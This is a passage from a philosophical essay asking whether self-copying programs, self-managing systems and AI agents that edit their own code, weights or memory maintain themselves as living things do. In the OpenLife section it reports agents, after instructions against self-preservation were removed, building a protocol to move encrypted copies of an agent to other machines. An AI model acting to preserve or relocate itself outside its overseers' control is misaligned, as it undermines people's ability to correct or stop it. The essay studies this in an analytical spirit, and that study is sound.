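A population of viruses can outlast its individual copies, so a defender could say that the population maintains itself. Disks fail and people delete files, so the code lasts for decades only if new copies replace the lost ones. Spafford expected existing viruses to keep spreading for many years even if nobody wrote another. But jokes also survive this way, when people pass them on before forgetting them. Each copy of a virus comes from an earlier copy and normally does nothing to preserve that earlier copy, so the copies form a family tree rather than a closed loop.

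### Tierra

The biologist Tom Ray also denied that viruses were alive, because he thought they were unlikely to evolve. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he counted a system as living if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution. He wrote Tierra to "synthesize rather than simulate life".

Tierra is a virtual computer, which means that a program on a real computer imitates it. Its machine language has only 32 instructions, and Ray designed it so that programs would have a reasonable chance of still working after a mutation. Its memory, which Ray calls the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. He started with one handwritten program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which copies itself as follows:

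1. It finds the markers at its beginning and end and calculates its length.
2. It requests a block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a virtual processor of its own.
5. It returns to step 2 and makes another copy.

In Ray's analogy, processor time stands for energy and memory for space. Tierra's operating system gives each program short turns on the real processor. It also stops other programs from writing in a program's block of memory, though they can still read and run the code there. Ray compares this protection to a cell membrane.

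When the soup is about 80% full, a routine that Ray calls the reaper begins to remove programs. It generally removes older programs first, but it removes a program sooner if it makes many errors. The reaper takes away the program's turns and frees its memory, but the code stays in place until something overwrites it.

To create the variation that evolution requires, the operating system flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, which puts an error in roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring. A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. If the flip makes a marker inside the ancestor match the end marker, the program measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those. The offspring lacks the copying routine, but it can reproduce by running the routine of a nearby host.

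Ray then saw hosts evolve resistance to parasites, and parasites evolve ways around it. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware Messenger.

Ray argues that these were new forms of life by contrasting them with ordinary simulations of evolution in two ways. In most such simulations, the simulator copies each creature's data and applies the programmer's standard of success. Tierra's programs contain their own copying instructions, and nobody planned the parasites. Like Bedau, Ray (1994) also says in *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* that such programs don't represent anything else.

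Boden would reply that virtual creatures have no metabolism. But even someone who accepts Ray's definition of life can doubt that his programs maintain themselves, because the definition doesn't mention maintenance. The ancestor has no routine for repairing its code. The operating system flips one random bit in the soup for every 10,000 instructions that run. The ancestor occupies 400 of the soup's 300,000 bits, so a flip would hit it on average once every 7.5 million instructions. In a full soup of about 375 ancestors, every program can copy itself once within about 300,000 instructions. The reaper therefore usually removes a program long before random damage does. A program can delay its removal by avoiding errors, but it can't repair its code.

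Tierra comes closest to closure with a later type of hyper-parasite that could copy itself only in a cluster of similar programs, which depended on one another to reproduce. If the members of a cluster stopped copying while other programs carried on, the reaper would eventually remove them all. But the operating system supplied their protected memory and processor time, and the programs did nothing to help maintain that system.

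### Replicators from random code

Ray had to write the first self-copying program himself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether such programs could arise without a hand-written ancestor. They started with a soup of 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. In their main programming language, only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were working instructions.

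In each round, called an epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end and ran the result as one program. It then split the pair and returned both halves to the soup. The instructions could change and copy bytes, so programs could rewrite themselves and their partners. The experimenters set no goal and gave no reward for copying.

Self-copying programs took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. This happened about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. Runs of 128 epochs, long enough for a replicator present at the start to spread, produced a takeover just 3 times in 1,000. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. But no replicators had appeared after billions of executions in a language called SUBLEQ, in which the shortest replicator the researchers could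 write took 60 bytes.

A follow-up from the same group at Google changes the explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector to recognize replicators before they took over. The interacting soup went through 5 million programs on average before the first one appeared. Searching uniformly random strings took 29 million, but searching strings in which about half the bytes were useful to a replicator took only 94,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but they need it to spread.

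Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025) describes his view that digital life evolves through symbiogenesis, in which small replicators merge into larger ones. When Knierim and colleagues limited the merging of copied fragments, replicators still emerged but did not take over. Merging may therefore help replicators spread, but it doesn't explain how the first one arises.

Self-maintenance depends more on what happens after a takeover than on how the first replicator arises. When a working replicator runs first in a pair, it overwrites its partner with its own code, whatever the partner contained. If the partner is a damaged copy, this repairs it. A single replicator is vulnerable. When the 2024 team put a handwritten one into a random soup, replicators took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. In a soup full of replicators, copies can repair one another.

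The soup is therefore a better candidate for closure than a population of computer viruses. Its copies preserve one another's code, much as the two memory routines recharge each other's memory. But the copies are little differentiated, because each helps to maintain the others in the same way, by overwriting them.

### Is life computation?

Agüera y Arcas, who founded the Google group, draws a much broader conclusion from this kind of work. The Long Now Foundation's *What is Intelligence?* (2025) quotes his claim that "everything alive is a computer". He means that replication and evolution are computational processes, not that living things are digital computers.

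In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, Agüera y Arcas starts his argument with the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1940s began to design a self-reproducing machine as a pattern in a cellular automaton. The machine reads a coded tape, builds a new machine from the instructions and copies the tape. Cells also follow coded instructions. For example, when a ribosome reads the three-letter sequence CGA, it adds the amino acid arginine to a protein. Agüera y Arcas concludes that DNA is literally a program and that ribosomes are tiny, noisy computers. He adds that any general-purpose computer can emulate any other, so the same computation can run in different materials.

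In 1994, a computer successfully ran von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine for the first time. The machine had 6,329 cells, plus a tape of 145,315 cells, and took 63 billion steps to build a copy of itself.

Spafford's blueprint objection applies less to this machine than to Tierra's programs. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that in automata of von Neumann's type, the rule for each cell is fairly simple and general, and the constructor is part of the replicator's own pattern. The machine therefore builds a copy of its own constructor, as ribosomes help to make ribosomes. A Tierra program, by contrast, relies on the operating system for the equivalent of cell division. So a replicator in software can include its own builder, though a processor still has to apply the rule to every cell.

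One objection to the wider thesis is that a process can be computable without being a computation. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, make this point about physical systems in general, not about Agüera y Arcas. Their example is the Watt governor, a mechanical regulator for steam engines. An engineer can describe its behaviour with an algorithm, but most people would say that it just follows its physical design. The objection is weaker for ribosomes, which do read a code one step at a time, than for much else that keeps a cell going, such as the flow of protons through a membrane.

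*Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* presents another objection, that software is independent of its hardware whereas a biological function is inseparable from its material. Agüera y Arcas accepts that cells compute very differently from laptops, but he treats them as different kinds of computer. Biological functions do differ from ordinary software in this way, but the objection doesn't show that the difference is essential. Some programs are also tied to their hardware and work only on one particular chip.

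Even if all living things compute, a system that runs the same computation doesn't necessarily maintain itself. A ribosome reads instructions and produces a protein that can replace a worn-out one. A laptop that emulates von Neumann's self-reproducing machine produces a copy of that machine in its memory, but the laptop's own parts still wear out.

### Systems that manage themselves

Replicators preserve code mainly by making more of it. Engineers have also tried to build systems that detect and repair their own faults. IBM warned in 2001 that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install and maintain. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, proposed systems that would manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. The name refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and temperature without conscious effort.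 Kephart and Chess, both researchers at IBM, describe four properties:

- *Self-configuration:* the system installs and sets up its components according to general policies.
- *Self-optimization:* it keeps adjusting itself to improve its performance or reduce its costs.
- *Self-healing:* it detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults in software and hardware.
- *Self-protection:* it defends itself against attacks and failures that spread from one part to another.

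They expected these to blur eventually into "a more general notion of self-maintenance".

The basic unit has a manager and a managed element, such as a database, a processor or a printer. The manager monitors the element, analyses the results, plans a response and executes it, drawing on shared knowledge at each stage. In one example, an accounting system installs five new modules, and tests then find errors in the output of three. The system goes back to its old version. A diagnostic component uses the log files to identify which module caused the errors, then sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the module.

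In this example, the system heals itself by returning to code that already worked, while a person writes the new repair. Kephart and Chess also imagine systems that install known patches, but somebody has to write those too. The manager's loop doesn't amount to closure either, because the managed element need not do anything to maintain the manager. Two managers could maintain each other, but they would be a more capable version of the two monitoring programs that restart one another after a crash.

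### Language models on call

Researchers now use language models to run these loops. The survey *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) still distinguishes the managing system from the managed one, and users still define the goals. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2024), which borrows Kephart and Chess's title, tested a team of language-model agents on a demonstration online shop and rated the team's autonomy at level 3 of 5.

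Later tests are more demanding. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 problems in live online services. The agents fixed the failure in 40.4% to 78.5% of attempts and diagnosed it correctly in 38.1% to 72.6%, depending on the agent, its model and the amount of distracting noise. Agents sometimes fixed failures they had misdiagnosed, by trying a familiar remedy or by watching whether the fault persisted and trying again. In one problem, which simulated a failing disk, the agents blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed checking the disk.

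In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested continuous maintenance instead of separate repairs. They introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once on average, and ran the agent every two minutes. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for noticing and locating faults. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the benchmark removed them, and the one that reached 2.4% was a rule-based program with no language model.

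These results are weak evidence about the limits of AI agents. Tian and colleagues deliberately made the workload heavy, and most faults lasted only four to twelve minutes. They used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of which was among the strongest models available. When each run had only five faults, one agent took 16.7% of them from detection through repair, compared with none under the full workload.

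However, even a perfect score would not show that an agent maintained itself. The agents repaired online shops, while the language models behind them ran on other computers that the agents did not maintain. Agents that repair the service they run on, or edit their own code, would be better candidates for self-maintenance.

### Does relying on an interpreter rule out closure?

None of these systems makes its own interpreter, in the broad sense of the processor or other program that carries out its instructions.

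| Candidate | What it depends on | What it produces or repairs | What would decay without its activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer virus | Its code; also host programs, processor, storage and power | New copies of its code | The population of copies, over years |
| Tierra program | Its code; also a virtual computer, the real one beneath it and power | New copies of its code, sometimes with a neighbour's help | Its lineage, as the reaper removes old programs |
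| Replicators in the random-code soup | Their shared code; also partners to overwrite, the interpreter, memory and power | New copies and replacements for damaged ones | The shared code, as mutations and other programs overwrite it |
| Autonomic system | Managers, settings and running services; also hardware, power, human goals and patches | Settings and running services, and managers if they restore one another | Running services and correct settings; installed code lasts longer |

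Like ordinary software, these systems rely on an interpreter, memory and power supply outside themselves, which rules out basic autonomy but not closure. Closure depends on whether the parts inside the system form a loop. An individual computer virus has no such loop, but the replicators in the soup do, and managers that restore one another could have one too.

Biological viruses consist of the same kinds of molecules as cells, but they have no ribosomes of their own and rely on an infected cell to build new viruses. If autonomy requires building one's own machinery, a biological virus fails for the same reason as a Tierra program, so excluding Tierra on these grounds is not simply prejudice against software.

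Relying on an outside interpreter therefore limits closure without necessarily ruling it out. These systems can maintain a pattern of code or a running service, using machinery that others supply.

The soup's code is vulnerable to constant overwriting, but its copies all do the same job. An autonomic system has parts with different jobs, such as monitoring and planning, but most of its code would survive on disk if the system stopped. A stronger candidate for self-maintenance would be a group of specialized programs that repaired one another's code and would lose it if the repairs stopped.

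## Do AI agents that rewrite their own code and memory achieve closure?

AI agents might form such a group. An agent is a language model running in a loop, with tools such as a file editor or web browser. The surrounding program, often called the scaffold, controls what the model reads and carries out the model's commands. Some agents now rewrite their scaffold, their stored memories or even the model. Whether any of them maintains itself depends partly on what counts as the agent.

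### What is the agent?

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which entity connected with a language model might have a mind. The same candidates come up for self-maintenance:

- the *model*, defined by its design and its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts;
- a *physical instance*, the hardware running the model at a given time;
- a *virtual instance*, the model as it takes part in one conversation, on whatever hardware;
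- a *thread*, a series of virtual instances that take over the same conversation, as when a service switches models halfway through;
- a *persona*, the character that the model plays.

Physical instances are hard to treat as individuals, because one chip may handle many conversations at once and one conversation may move between data centres. Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance and two views that involve personas.

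The result of the closure check depends on which system is checked. The weights are a stored file that ordinary use doesn't change, so a model considered alone maintains nothing. As a virtual instance runs, it stores numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and later tokens draw on them. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that by the time Llama 3 70B reaches its 101st token, it is drawing on 64,000 links to earlier positions. But later entries depend on earlier ones without helping to preserve them, so the instance accumulates a record without achieving closure.

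An agent that keeps notes in files is a more promising candidate for closure. If it reads the notes at the start of each session and rewrites them before the end, the notes and the session affect each other.

We could also count the people who pay the agent's bills and replace its disks as part of the system. That larger system maintains far more of what it depends on, but people do most of the maintenance. They would go on living and building computers without the agent, so the agent would resemble the constraint in Montévil and Mossio's diagram that depends on a loop without helping to maintain it.

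### Agents that edit their own code

AI models can easily rewrite a scaffold. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that does this repeatedly. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version replaces proof with testing:

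1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The outer program tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the outer program discards it.

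The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing whole files. Its descendants added an editor that could replace a few lines at a time, and a routine that tried several solutions and had a model choose the best. These changes also helped when the agents ran on a different language model.

In this system, a handwritten procedure turns the test logs into an instruction for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. Their agents developed ways to remember earlier attempts and track performance. Agents that had improved themselves at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were then better at producing agents that grade mathematics.

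*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) instead gave the editing agent better evidence, such as a record of how an agent from another lineage had solved a task it had failed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) applied the method to AIDE², an agent that does machine-learning research.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed | How the system selects changes | Score before and after |
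|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools, prompts, workflow | Language model, archive, rule for choosing parents | Keeps versions that can edit code; high scorers have more offspring | SWE-bench (bugs in real software): 20% to 50%; Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages): 14.2% to 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure for making changes | Language model, tests and, in the main experiments, rule for choosing parents | High scorers have more offspring | Polyglot: 8.4% to 26.7% |
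| Mendel Gödel Machine | Tools, prompts, workflow | Language model, search procedure | Favours lineages with good results | 60 SWE-bench tasks: 68.3% to 78.3%; 60 Polyglot tasks: 50.8% to about 93% |
| AIDE² | Search strategy, memory management | Language models, budget, hidden tests | Keeps a version only if it beats the best so far | Overall grade: 0.703 to 0.778 |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the systems used different models and tasks. There is also some doubt about how much self-editing adds. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatic scaffold changes did not consistently beat the simpler method of using more computation for each answer.

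A Darwin Gödel Machine agent that writes a much better version of itself still isn't maintaining itself, because it leaves the old version unchanged in the archive instead of repairing it. The versions form a family tree, as copies of a computer virus do.

The outer program also performs the function that looks most like self-preservation. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so each agent had to build on the latest version. An agent that broke its own editing tool could not fix it, so the outer program had to return to the last version that could still edit code.

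In AIDE²'s main run, a human-designed research agent rewrote a different agent, not itself. It proposed 99 rewrites over eight days, and the system accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues later gave the rewriting job to one of the discovered agents. It also produced improvements that passed the tests, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at the job than the human-designed agent.

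Researchers are also making the remaining fixed parts editable. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents they score, although the standard stays fixed within each stage of the search. An agent might eventually be able to edit its archive, tests and selection rule too. But it would not need to edit them to keep them in existence, because code stays on the disk even if nobody edits it.

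### Agents that edit their own weights

A language model can also write changes to its own weights. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights tools for inspecting itself as it worked on mathematics problems. The model could, for example, compare one layer's activity between problems it had got right and problems it had got wrong, then write a program that removed the difference from the layer's output. In ordinary training, and in most earlier self-improving systems, a standard optimization algorithm calculates the changes instead.

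In each round, the model produced eight possible edits. The researchers' software tested them on 500 hidden problems and merged the best one into the weights if it raised the score. The edited model then wrote the next set. The software accepted an edit in four of the five rounds, and accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. That figure is probably too favourable, because the software used the same problems to choose which edits to keep. On 500 separate problems, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

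*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that acts in an environment. By examining its own record, the agent found a habit that wasted about a third of its steps. It traced the habit to one direction inside its network and weakened it with a small change to one layer. Of the four model sizes tested, only the largest, which also had 27 billion weights, found an edit worth keeping.

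This loop is tighter than those of the self-editing scaffolds, because the weights that change also produce the next change. But the loop doesn't keep the weights in existence, since they would stay exactly as they were if the model never edited itself again. Cells, by contrast, have to keep making ribosomes because the old ones fail.

A defender of software autonomy could reply that unchanged code can stop working. Websites alter their log-in procedures, and other programs stop supporting old formats. An agent that never updated its code might eventually be unable to do anything. This is a real form of dependence on its own activity, though the code only becomes less useful and doesn't itself decay.

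### Six agents on the open internet

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents internet access, a budget and no assigned task. The agents, called sami, liv, nyx, uro, me and ne, had run for about twelve weeks by mid-June 2026. Two used versions of Claude, two used Gemini, one used GPT and one used Gemma, a smaller model that ran locally.

A scheduler woke each agent at regular intervals, called heartbeats. The platform then loaded files the agent had written about who it was and how it should act. Its longer-term memory was a network of short statements. A language model judged from their meaning whether two statements were related, how strongly, and whether one described a cause of the other. After about ten weeks, the main part of sami's network had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links.

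Background processes pruned this network, drew general lessons from it and proposed changes to the identity files. An agent's actions thus changed its memories, which changed its files, which affected its next actions.

Each call to a language model cost money, and the researchers treated running out of money as death. Early on, the first agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget waking up only to go back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose the name sami and rewrote its identity file around a greeting to the self that would wake next. Later, the agents could set the interval themselves.

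No agent earned enough to keep running beyond the initial balance of $600. From 9 May, the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. Around day 79, sami published a collection of its essays, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first money any agent had earned outside a task set by the researchers, and it equaled a third of one day's basic income.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. The agents lacked adequate machinery for sustained, self-directed work, and software has few ways to earn money online because phone verification and similar checks assume a human user. They also observe that models that competently solve assigned problems are much weaker at finding the problems they would need to solve to keep themselves going.

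The agents protected one another to some extent. When one exposed a fraudulent marketplace, the others received a warning. The agents also signed records of one another's memories to confirm that each was still the same agent, and they built a protocol for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the group agreed that its host machine was dead.

Several features of the study make it hard to say how much of this behaviour came from the agents:

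- The platform's default instructions said that the agent had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and described the agents as artificial life. Activity that the agents started themselves then rose steeply, but the researchers can't separate this change from others they made.
- People created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. A seventh agent, kei, applied changes to code and settings under human oversight.
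- The agents could find out about the project. They sometimes discussed it, and some of them proposed changes that the researchers adopted.

Masumori and colleagues do not claim that the agents achieve closure or autopoiesis. They present the study as showing that researchers can investigate self-maintenance outside a closed simulation.

### What keeps a persona going?

OpenLife's identity files have an effect only if its platform, OpenClaw, loads them. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated another OpenClaw agent, a personal agent called Paul that had begun to talk about Paul as someone else. OpenClaw had supplied the description of Paul at the start of the session but failed to supply it when the session resumed, although the conversation history was intact.

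Fraile Navarro reproduced the failure by running automated heartbeats and then sending a message from a person. None of the 20 sessions failed when the platform supplied the description on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it supplied the description only once, and a single heartbeat was enough to cause the failure. Restoring the description brought Paul back in all ten sessions that tested this.

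The history could sometimes replace the description. When the agent had just talked with a person and the conversation included many references to Paul, the persona survived the agent's next turn without the description in all 20 sessions.

By Di Paolo and Thompson's test for closure, these experiments show that the persona depends on its description and on the platform. Nothing in Paul's case shows that the platform depends on the persona. The persona is also precarious, much more so than the weights or the code, because it can disappear within one turn.

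In OpenLife, the persona also rewrites its own description. This loop is the closest any of these agents comes to closure, but only half of it is precarious, because the description would stay on the disk for years without the persona. An engineer could make both halves precarious by having the platform delete any description the agent hadn't renewed within a week, but only the added rule would make the description precarious. In the two memory routines, the electric charge leaks away without any such rule.

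*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) uses the term "autopoietic closure" more loosely, for an agent whose outputs become part of the data that reshapes it. Under this definition, the outputs must influence the agent but need not maintain it. In a small experiment, Tallam changed an agent's self-description to make it more decisive, let it build up memories, then restored the original description. The original agent scored 2 on the scale used, the altered agent 7, and the restored agent 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change persisted through its memories.

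The experiment used only five tasks and another model as the judge, but it suggests a test for closure. A researcher could delete an agent's self-description and see whether the agent rebuilt it from its memories, then delete the memories and see whether the self-description helped restore them. OpenLife's background processes might pass the first half, since they already use memories to propose changes to the identity files. The second half looks harder because a short description can't contain most of what the memories recorded.

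### Is a budget a metabolism?

Masumori and colleagues call OpenLife's budget a metabolism. The budget pays for real computing, unlike the simulated energy packets that Boden dismissed. An experimenter who typed in a larger balance would also have to pay a larger bill. In this respect the budget is more like the battery charge of Grey Walter's tortoise, although the tortoise was better at recharging itself.

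OpenLife's agents get their money from outside, just as a plant gets its sunlight. This does not rule out autonomy, which, according to *A Matter of Time* (2026), depends on whether a system helps to maintain the constraints it relies on. The agents do this to a limited extent, because some of the money pays for the processes that prune and reorganize their memories. The rest pays for thinking and acting, on machines that somebody else maintains.

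OpenLife's budget also differs from a metabolism in that it falls only when an agent's software calls a model. A bacterium that stops working runs down, but an agent that never woke would never run out of money. If an agent did run out, its files would remain intact, and anyone could revive it by adding funds. Boden allows for suspended animation, so revival alone doesn't show that the agent wasn't alive. But nothing the agent is made of would have broken down in the meantime, so it would count as dead only under the experiment's rules.

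The same group's earlier project also had this feature. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes small programs written for Ethereum, a network of computers that runs programs for a currency called ether. Each program sold digital images of itself and created a slightly mutated copy when it had saved enough ether. On a test network, the population reached 225.

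Ethereum doesn't let such a program start its own actions, so these programs paid outsiders slightly more than it cost to trigger them. This gave people a reason to keep the programs active even if they didn't care about them. But the ether paid for actions and copies, not repairs. A program with no ether could do nothing, though its code would remain on the network.

A budget can limit what an agent does, and even fund some of its upkeep, without being a metabolism in the strong sense. It would come closer if the agent had to keep earning and spending to avoid falling apart.

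### Who maintains what?

The table applies the closure check to the agent and its files together, part by part. Its entries combine the best results from different systems, so no single agent does everything listed.

| Part | Who produces it | Who repairs it | What decays without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | People write the first version; agents write later ones | Agents propose changes; outer programs or people test and install them | The code's usefulness, as other software changes |
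| Memory and identity files | Mostly the agent | The agent's background processes | Their accuracy; the files remain |
| Weights | AI companies, with small edits by the model in a few experiments | Operators, who keep copies | Nothing |
| Budget | Researchers, apart from one $5 sale | Researchers, who top it up | Nothing, since only activity spends it |
| Accounts | Mostly people | People, with some help from agents | Access, if a service demands renewal |
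| Hardware and power | Manufacturers and power companies | Technicians | Nothing; the hardware wears out either way |

Memory is the best case for self-maintenance, because the agent produces most of it and keeps it in order. Its contents also do most to distinguish one agent from another that uses the same model. However, the last column contains no part that would physically disappear if the agent stopped. An active persona would disappear, but it is something the agent does rather than a stored part.

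### An earlier verdict on language models

Before most of these systems existed, *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argued that language models are not autonomous agents. The paper used three conditions that a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets. The bacterium produces and sustains itself (individuality), its needs make some things good or bad for it (normativity), and it is the source of its own behaviour (interactional asymmetry).

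Later agents have made the most progress on the third condition. Barandiaran and Almendros described ChatGPT as reactive because it waited for a prompt, though they acknowledged that a scaffold could partly change this. In OpenLife, the agents eventually sent most of their chat messages when nobody had written to them in the previous 15 minutes. A scheduler still woke the agents, but they could change the schedule.

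On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros objected that ChatGPT isn't precarious and that its goals come from outside, through the measure of error its developers use in training. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) endorses the second point for current generative AI. That point is a weak objection, since a bacterium didn't choose to seek sugar either. The lack of precariousness is a better reason to deny that these agents have norms of their own. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without energy, whereas a Darwin Gödel Machine agent with a low score can stay in the archive as long as one with a high score. OpenLife's agents are closer to having norms of their own, since overspending stops them from acting, but the researchers decided that this should count as death.

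On individuality, Barandiaran and Almendros argued that a language model is not produced by its own activity or even directly affected by it. The second claim is now out of date, because OpenLife's agents run on files they wrote and the model in Zhang and Li's experiment changed its own weights. OpenLife's agents also became easier to tell apart by their unprompted writing, although they still sounded alike in conversation. But becoming distinctive is different from producing oneself, and the first claim still largely holds because people and other programs supply almost everything that keeps these agents running.

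## How much of its own hardware and energy supply would an AI system have to maintain?

A defender of software autonomy can accept that AI agents rely on outside help and reply that no organism is self-sufficient either. Plants need sunlight, animals breathe oxygen released by plants and microbes, tapeworms live in other animals' intestines, and people rely on gut bacteria to break down fibre. If depending on outside things ruled out autonomy, nothing alive would be autonomous. So a critic has to explain which kinds of help an autonomous system can accept, not just list what an agent gets from others.

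### Resources and repairs

Bich (2019), in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, argues that people who see a problem here confuse closure with self-sufficiency. It matters whether outsiders supply materials that the system processes with its own machinery or control the processes that build that machinery. Bacteria that live inside other organisms often swap amino acids with their hosts, and Bich sees no difficulty in this, because every organism exchanges matter with its surroundings.

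Bich even allows a closed system to depend on a constraint it doesn't produce. Before cells existed, sets of molecules that helped to make one another may have been held together by tiny pores in rock instead of a membrane. Such a set would have closure even though it did nothing to make the pore. A functionalist could say that a chip plays the same role for the two memory routines that preserve each other's code. But the processor carries out all the routines' operations, while a pore only keeps molecules together as they react with one another.

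Parasites and organelles, the working parts inside cells, are a good test of the distinction. *Chlamydia* bacteria can reproduce only inside the cells of other organisms, from which they take ATP and many building materials. But they build their own proteins with their own ribosomes, so they still do much of their own repair. Mitochondria, which make most of the ATP in human cells, descend from free-living bacteria and also have DNA and ribosomes. Yet human mitochondrial DNA codes for only 13 proteins, and the cell makes the more than 1,000 others from genes in its nucleus. A mitochondrion is therefore part of an autonomous system, the cell, rather than an autonomous system itself.

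Vitamin B12 shows that the distinction is a matter of degree. It is a working part of two enzymes in human cells, but only certain microbes make it, so people import a ready-made piece of a constraint. They remain autonomous because their cells build the rest of those enzymes and thousands of others.

If a program's hardware counts as part of it, an ordinary program makes less of itself than a mitochondrion does, since it makes none of its circuits. OpenLife's agents relied on researchers for funds, but even an agent that earned its own money would be buying its repairs from someone else.

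### Could a data centre and its staff form one system?

Moreno (2017), in *¿Qué significa hoy la idea de autonomía para la Biología?*, points out that a cell avoids an endless regress of makers by making its own constraints. Factories make a server's chips, other factories make the equipment for those factories, and people run and repair them all. For a server, the regress ends only in a system that includes all these makers, and perhaps the program is part of that system.

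The theory of extended autopoiesis, as described in *Towards an enactive origin of life* (Virgo, 2015), identifies an organism with its network of processes, which includes moving and reacting to stimuli as well as chemistry. The limits of the network need not match the surface of the body. Some diving insects, for example, stay alive underwater by carrying and maintaining a layer of air, which they breathe from while more oxygen seeps in from the water. Virgo also quotes Maturana and Varela's remark that anyone who describes a machine with feedback through its environment is really describing "a larger machine" that includes that environment.

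Villalobos and Razeto-Barry (2020), in *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?*, reply that the extended view misreads the original theory and that living beings are autopoietic *bodies*. One of their criteria for a body is that it resists dissipation. Stapleton, in *Putting Autopoietic Bodies Under Pressure*, objects that whether something resists dissipation depends on background conditions. A jellyfish, for example, keeps its shape in the sea but collapses on a beach. *Entrenchment implies that physiological and developmental processes are not organism-bound* takes a middle position, in which these processes reach beyond the organism but still centre on it. Virgo, in *The necessity of extended autopoiesis*, holds that the body keeps an organism distinct from its surroundings and from other organisms, even though the autopoietic network reaches further.

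Even on the extended view, a data centre, its staff and its programs don't form a closed system. The staff replace the disks that store the programs, and the programs may control the cooling and pay the staff, but nobody there makes chips, builds transformers or grows food. To close the system, we would have to keep adding suppliers until we had something like an industrial economy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, in a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee (*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

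If that larger system is autonomous, the autonomy belongs to the whole, not the software. A mitochondrion doesn't become autonomous by being part of an autonomous cell. The people in an economy are autonomous, but only because their own bodies maintain them. It also isn't clear that the economy itself is autonomous. Moreno argues that a collective is an autonomous individual only if its functions form a hierarchy under a regulatory centre, which rules out a flock of birds and seems to rule out a market economy.

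An economy could come to depend on AI to run its power grids and factories. The software would then help maintain the people and machines that maintain it, much as a mitochondrion helps maintain the cell it depends on. This would give it a larger part in its own maintenance than today's agents have, but it wouldn't make the software autonomous in its own right.

### Whose energy is it?

A data centre takes in electricity and gives off heat, which resembles metabolism. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, accept that AI systems, like all physical systems, need energy and have to deal with waste, but they classify AI as an artifact, not a living subject.

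One argument against comparing an AI system's energy use with metabolism is that the energy use belongs to the support system, not the algorithm. The same algorithm can run on an efficient chip or a wasteful one, and much of a data centre's electricity may power fans and pumps that would cool the hardware whatever program it ran.

This is right about algorithms, which are abstract, but less convincing about a running program, which is a physical process. Someone could also describe a bacterium's organization without mentioning its energy use, but the bacterium still uses energy. Boden left a pacemaker out of the body because the body neither built it nor maintains it. That is a better reason to call an AI system's hardware mere support. If the system built and repaired its own chips, pumps and power supplies, they would be parts of the system, and the energy they used would be the system's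 own.

### Von Neumann's sea of parts

Such a system would need machines that could make all the machines in it. John von Neumann, whose self-copying pattern in a cellular automaton came later, first imagined a physical version. It floats in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape:

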